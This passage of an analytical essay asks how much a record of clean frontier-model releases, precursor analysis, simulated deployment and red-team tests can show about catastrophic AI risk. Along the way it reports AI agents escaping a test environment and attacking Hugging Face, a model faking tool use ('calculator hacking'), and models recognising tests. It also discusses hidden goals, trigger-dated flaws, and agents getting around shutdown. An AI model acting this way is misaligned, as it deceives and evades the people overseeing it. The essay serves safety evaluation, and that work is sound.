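This step is a rough illustration, because the 0.4 comes from mistakes on test questions and nobody has measured the equivalent for dangerous flaws. As with conversations, the same correlation can also produce different bounds. If there is a 40% chance that all ten versions share one outcome and a 60% chance that they are independent, their correlation is 0.4 and the bound is 88%. If the versions instead have the same underlying chance of being dangerous, and that chance is uncertain and follows a beta distribution,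 the bound is 66%. All three bounds are far above 26%, so correlation matters a lot if it is anywhere near 0.4, but the estimate is too rough to distinguish 70% from 80%.

A lower correlation does less damage:

| Versions | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The right-hand column shows that at a correlation of 0.4, grouping the models differently hardly changes the result, because twenty-five versions count as about half an independent version more than five do. The argument over generations matters only if the correlation is low.

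An analyst could also correct for the same similarity twice. Grouping GPT-5.4 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro already accounts for the similarity between them. The analyst can still apply a correlation between families afterwards, but it has to be estimated by comparing different families. A correlation estimated from several versions of one model would correct for their similarity again and make the record look weaker than it is.

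### Why a high bound is not a high risk

A bound of 45% for five versions is only a ceiling, and much lower figures, including zero, fit the record better:

| True chance that a version is dangerous (q) | Chance that five versions all stay clean (s = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 45% | 5% |

Someone who began by thinking that 1% and 10% were equally likely would now put about 62% on the lower figure, a small shift towards safety. In this model, a clean record can never make danger more likely. Someone with good independent reasons to think q is around 1%, such as knowledge of how developers train and test their models, doesn't have to raise that estimate because the number of trials is small. But the estimate must rest mostly on those reasons, since so few trials can't distinguish 1% from 10% with any confidence.

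The value of q also differs from the chance that the next version will cause a catastrophe. If people use the next version as they used the earlier ones, the chance that it reveals itself as dangerous is q × s, and ten clean independent versions put this chance below 26% whatever s is. The difference between q and q × s matters when use changes. Suppose one version in five is dangerous, but only one dangerous version in ten reveals itself because few people give models control of anything critical. Each release then has a 2% chance of revealing a danger, and ten in a row would stay clean 82% of the time. If companies connected models to power grids and s rose to 90%, the chance per release would be 18%, even though q had not changed.

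### When danger is a matter of degree

The two-level model divides versions into safe and dangerous ones. This division suits risks from a hidden harmful goal better than risks from accidents or deliberate misuse, because any capable model might occasionally contribute to either.

If every capable version has the same small chance of giving an attacker the help needed for a successful attack, it doesn't matter whether the attempts involved one version or twenty. In either case, a thousand serious attempts without a success would put the chance below 0.3% per attempt.

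Real versions probably fall between these extremes, each with its own level of risk. The bound from counting independent versions still holds, but it applies to the average chance that a version causes a catastrophe during its deployment. For ten versions, this average is at most 26%. The bound may be much looser than necessary because it ignores each version's individual trials. An analyst who knew how many serious attempts each version had withstood, and how much versions differed, could tighten it, but nobody knows the number of attempts.

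This assumption matters more than any other in the calculation. Changing J from 25 to 3 raises the bound from 11% to 63%. Assuming that every version carries the same small risk, rather than that each version is either dangerous or safe, can lower the bound from tens of percent per version to a fraction of a percent per attempt. Those two figures measure different things, and a developer would need both.

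### The count a sceptic would defend

One objection to the estimate of a handful of trials is that it starts with record holders, and a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be dangerous. If GPT-5.3 Codex was capable enough to count, so was every other model that scored at least as high.

Epoch AI's data contain 12 such models up to 2 August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. GPT-5.6 Luna falls a hundredth of a point below the threshold, which shows how arbitrary an exact cutoff is. If the threshold is lowered to 153.7, the bottom of the 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex's score, the count rises to 23 and includes models from Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

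GPT-6 Astra and the November releases would bring the count to about 30. TecAdmin lists eight products for November, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so November adds at most seven versions. Thirty independent versions with s = 1 give a bound of just under 10%. Some of the 30 may not belong in the count, because the index measures general ability and a model can score well on it without being good at hacking. But the count also leaves out several autumn releases and every version that companies used only internally.

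The sceptic also has a reason to reject the correlation of 0.4, because models that give the same wrong answers don't necessarily share dangerous tendencies. Even closely related models can behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

But for most of the count to survive, the correlation would have to be very low, meaning that developers produce dangerous flaws almost independently of one another despite all that their models have in common. For 30 versions to count as at least 20 independent ones, the correlation must be below 0.02. At 0.1, which is still much lower than researchers have found for wrong answers, 30 versions count as about eight, and the bound is 32%.

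A better reply is that the versions are correlated, but this also makes the next version easier to predict. Suppose the beta distribution used earlier applies, with ten clean versions, a correlation of 0.4 and an average chance of danger of 66%, the highest consistent with the record. The chance that an eleventh version is dangerous is then only about 9%, because correlated versions tend to be all safe or all dangerous, and ten safe ones are a strong sign that the next will be safe too. With ten independent versions, the corresponding figure is 26%.

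The reply works if the eleventh version resembles the first ten as much as they resemble each other. METR doubted that even Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were similar enough for strong assurance. A new record holder is also, by definition, more capable than everything before it. If greater capability makes a flaw dangerous, the eleventh version may differ from the first ten in the way that matters most.

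Even if the sceptic is right that there are 30 versions and that they are independent, the record can't rule out a dangerous flaw in one of every eleven models. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean versions, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299. The 23 models in Epoch AI's data appeared at about three a month, and at that pace the remaining 269 versions would take more than seven years.

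## Can smaller failures and tests make up for the missing trials?

Major accidents in many industries follow a run of minor ones, such as a valve that sticks without doing harm. The AI record contains plenty of minor failures, so someone who thinks a handful of trials understates the evidence can point to them. If large failures usually begin as small ones, a record of small failures that all stopped early is evidence about large ones, even though no large one has occurred.

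### How the nuclear industry scores a near miss

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor survived. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and about half the core melted. That summer the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find such warnings in the records of American plants. A precursor is an event that could have damaged a reactor's core if more things had gone wrong.

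NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts turn a partial failure into a probability. They start with a computer model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures that could damage the core and gives each failure a probability. They then treat whatever failed during the event as certain to fail. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed on another day. For each sequence that could still follow, the model multiplies the chances of the remaining failures. The total over all these sequences is the event's score. An event usually counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it scores at least one in a thousand.

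For example, a transformer at the Catawba plant in South Carolina shorted out during a storm in February 1996 and cut a reactor off from the grid. The reactor had shut down but was still hot. A breaker then failed to close, which left one of the two emergency circuits without power for 2 hours and 25 minutes. The core suffered no damage, but the event scored 2 in 1,000.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a score is calculated. Suppose the remaining emergency supply had a 4% chance of failing before the grid came back, and the operators then had a 5% chance of not restoring power in time. The chance of core damage would be 4% × 5%, or 2 in 1,000. The real model applies the same principle to many more sequences.

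This method makes up for the shortage of trials by dividing an accident into parts. Plants lose outside power and test their generators far more often than they melt a core, so analysts can estimate the probability of each part from many trials even if the whole accident has never happened. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the first study searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated one severely damaged core per 430 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, when plants were making changes after Three Mile Island, the estimate was one per 6,250. Worldwide, there has been one accident per 6,700 reactor-years to date.

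The number of minor failures matters much less than how close they came to an accident. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American nuclear plants had 74 precursors in ten years, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry had an estimated 40% chance of leading to core damage, one of the highest in the programme's history, so it counts as much as 400 events with a 0.1% chance each.

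### What would an AI precursor need?

To score an AI incident this way, an analyst would need to know the path from the small failure to the large one. To cause a disaster by hacking, an AI agent might first escape its test environment and attack an outside system. It would then have to reach something critical, such as a power grid, and do lasting damage before anyone could stop it. OpenAI's agents completed the early steps when they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has good estimates of how likely the later steps are, so the incident could deserve a score of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

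Researchers can measure some of the steps. Anthropic's replays, for example, showed that a model that had broken off an attack would usually have continued. Precursor analysts reason similarly about a generator that happened to start. But the replays cover only one step, and for some catastrophes people don't agree on what the steps are. An AI system might seize control from humans by a route nobody has thought of, which a risk model built from known sequences would leave out.

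For a small failure to warn of a large one, both must also have the same cause. The valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island stuck in the same way, so the earlier failure at Davis-Besse was a warning about Three Mile Island. A model's mistakes on tax forms are no warning about sabotage, because lack of skill alone can cause them. When an agent breaks rules to finish an impossible task, that is more likely to be a warning of a serious failure. If training rewarded the agent for getting around obstacles, the same habit could lead it to get around a person who tries to shut it down.

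The absence of precursors is evidence against carelessness and bad judgement, but much weaker evidence that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Repairs to a model are also harder to interpret than replacing a faulty breaker, which removes the cause of the failure. Training a model on examples of its own misbehaviour may remove the cause, or it may only teach the model to behave well in similar cases.

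The nuclear programme also depends on a nearly complete record. The law requires American plants to report failures of safety equipment, and NRC inspectors work on site, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Anthropic and OpenAI discovered some of their incidents only afterwards, and neither had an on-site inspector to notice what they missed.

Even without all the probabilities, AI companies could copy the NRC's practice of scoring dangerous conditions as well as events. If a safety pump was broken for three months but never needed, NRC analysts still calculate how much the fault raised the risk. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing for some contractors for 11 months, which was a condition of this kind. A precursor score would depend on what those contractors could have done, whether or not any of them tried.

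### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Precursors come from a model already in use, but developers want to find failures before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests a new model on stored conversations. The researchers remove personal details from an earlier model's conversations and pick some at random. They cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of failure, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The share of answers with a given failure is the predicted rate of that failure after release.

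The researchers tested this method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table shows five of the 20 kinds of failure, as rates per 100,000 answers:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
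|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models fail, did so in 7. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

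However, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. Many rates had barely changed, and for those it is hard to improve on a forecast of no change. Among the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. Developers most need forecasts of these larger changes, but 8 out of 11 could easily be luck.

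The largest error involved what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. When Williams and colleagues removed that source of error from the comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

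Rare failures are harder to predict. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Finding an unfamiliar failure takes even more data, because someone has to recognise it as a pattern. The researchers in the GPT-5.4 study assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, the audit could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. For a single known failure that the audit never missed, the rule of three would lower that limit to about 1 in 230,000.

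The researchers suggest finding rarer failures by deliberately choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice afterwards. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities could also help. But neither method can find a failure that requires a kind of conversation nobody has had yet, such as one involving a tool the earlier model didn't have.

### When the model uses tools

A rehearsal is much harder when the model uses tools. A chatbot's answer depends mostly on the conversation, but an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original run. Letting an untested model act on the real systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

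OpenAI's solution is to have another model make up plausible tool responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from the same time, a collection of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge then tried to tell the real run from the simulated one. It picked the wrong run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the rate expected from guessing.

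That result is encouraging, but the judge was also a language model, and a simulator can produce plausible responses without producing the ones that matter. The agents in Anthropic's incidents encountered a broken shutdown command and a real company with nearly the same name as their fictional target. A simulator that imitates ordinary runs would rarely invent such conditions. Having the original run helps because the simulator can then repeat the tool failures from that run, and the researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

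### How much does a clean safety test prove?

Developers also test models with harmful requests. One public collection, AdvBench, contains 520. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a tester should learn if a model gives no harmful answers in such a test.

Suppose the tester is deciding between two possibilities: the model gives harmful answers at a rate p, or at half that rate. A clean test of n independent prompts is more likely under the lower rate. It multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by

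((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n.

If p is 1% and n is 520, the result is about 14. A tester who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now be 93% confident in the lower one. If p is 0.1%, the result is only 1.3, and the tester's confidence rises from 50% to 56%.

| Higher rate (p) | Confidence in half that rate after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to multiply the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|
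| 1% | 93% | 460 |
| 0.1% | 56% | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 51% | 46,000 |
| 0.0001% | 50% | 4.6 million |

Kaur disputes some critics' conclusion that clean results on safety tests are worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, Kaur points out, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful answer. A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so a test with only one also favours the lower rate. When the harm rate is below about 0.13%, a test with one harmful answer carries more evidence than a clean test, and it favours the higher rate.

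These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the answers have a correlation of 0.01, the 520 prompts count as about 84 independent ones under the usual formula, and the clean test at a 1% harm rate multiplies the odds by about 1.5 instead of 14. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, but collections of harmful requests often contain many versions of the same few ideas, so some loss of evidence is likely.

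A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur shows that the strength of the evidence depends on how differently safe and dangerous models would behave in the test. If both would fail half the time, the result doesn't help tell them apart. But if a dangerous model would fail half the time and a safe one only 1% of the time, ten runs without a failure multiply the odds that the model is safe by more than 900. That is much stronger evidence than 520 ordinary prompts can provide, but it requires that the runs are independent and that someone knows how to build such a test.

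### Models that recognise tests

A dangerous model might pass every test if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Many of the tests were easy to recognize because they contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

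A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also examined GPT-5.2's reasoning. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, it reasoned about how people were overseeing or scoring it in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Take the test that a dangerous model would fail half the time, and suppose there is a 90% chance that the model recognises the whole set of runs as a test and behaves well throughout. It will then pass every run with a probability of at least 90%, however many runs there are, so a clean result can multiply the odds of safety by at most about 1.1. Even a thousand runs can't raise this limit, because they aren't independent: if the model recognises the test, it passes them all.

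Simulated deployment has a clear advantage here because real people wrote the conversations. The researchers' three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. But the conversations are realistic partly because they are ordinary, and almost none gives a model the chance to cause a catastrophe. A test that does has to include something unusual, such as an unguarded password to a critical system, and that may itself raise the model's test awareness.

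The measurements also cover only one company's model. The checks for several kinds of misbehaviour rely on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss intentions that don't appear there.

### Starting with less critical uses

In a real deployment, there is no test for an AI system to detect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that society will find most dangerous flaws by introducing AI gradually, because a system will have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make important decisions. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

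They add that businesses have reasons to be careful. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how far companies could expand each round of testing. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, did better than Uber and Cruise, which took more risks. The essay also describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals, a flaw that more of the same checks would not have revealed.

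Gradual deployment works well if failures happen one at a time. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage a million home computers and starts with 1,000. Because of a flaw, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of wiping any given computer, independently of the others. There is a 95% chance that it wipes at least one computer within a month, and the company can stop after losing about three.

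Now suppose that the flaw does nothing until a particular date, or until a certain message reaches every agent. The trial with 1,000 computers will go perfectly, and so will every later stage before the trigger. Then all million computers will fail on the same day. The gradual start will have given no warning, because none of the earlier stages tested the conditions in which the flaw appears.

The essay concedes that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and proposes not giving one company so much control. If ten companies each manage a tenth of the computers with unrelated agents, a flaw in one agent can destroy only a tenth of the data. That protection is much weaker if the ten agents share a base model, and even models from different developers tend to make some of the same mistakes.

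Contact between agents causes a similar problem. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a message board that about 1,200 agents shared, so a cautious trial with ten agents might not have produced it. Moving from ten agents to a thousand can create new circumstances even if the model and the task stay the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to move from minor tasks to critical ones, but AI companies often use a new model in their own research before releasing it to the public. If the danger is that a model will sabotage safety research, this early use is among the most critical. Against deliberate deception, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other defences, including examining a model's internal workings and using AI to detect deception. Those defences may work, but good behaviour in minor tasks can't show that they do.

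### Which methods add independent trials?

A method can supply new evidence about one model, or about how often developers produce a dangerous one:

| Method | New evidence about this model | New evidence about how developers make models |
|---|---|---|
| More conversations of familiar kinds | Very little | Almost none |
| Replaying one incident many times | Precise, but about one situation | Almost none |
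| Rehearsing a release with old conversations | A lot about familiar situations, little about others | At most one trial per new model |
| Testing in new kinds of situation | A lot, if the model doesn't recognise the tests | At most one trial per model tested |
| Training another model separately | Only indirect | Part of a trial |

For a decision about one model, the most useful addition is a wider variety of test situations. If testers could draw 59 situations at random from all the high-stakes situations a model will ever face, and the model behaved well in all 59, they could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 5% of the full set. Nobody can draw such a sample, because many of the situations haven't arisen yet, but testers can at least vary the tools, the instructions, the number of agents and the reasons a task might be impossible.

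Tests of this kind could partly make up for the small number of models. If a developer could reliably find out what its new model would do in dangerous situations, it would not need a long record of earlier models to decide whether to release it. The number of models matters so much because current tests leave a lot of doubt about how a new one would behave.

More evidence about training methods requires more models. A developer could train ten models that differ only in their random seed. In one study, the wrong answers of such models had a correlation of about 0.38. If their dangerous tendencies were equally correlated, the ten models would provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones. At 0.24, the study's figure for different models, they would provide about as much as 3.2.

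Training ten frontier models would be extremely expensive. Small models are cheap enough to train by the dozen, and 59 clean ones, if independent, would show that a training method produces a flawed small model less than 5% of the time. But a small model may be unable to do the harm in question, or to hide a goal, so the result might not apply to a large one. It would be cheaper to test models that developers have already trained but decided not to release. These models have not passed the screening that released models have, so testing all of them in the same situations would give a higher, and probably more accurate, estimate of how often training goes wrong.
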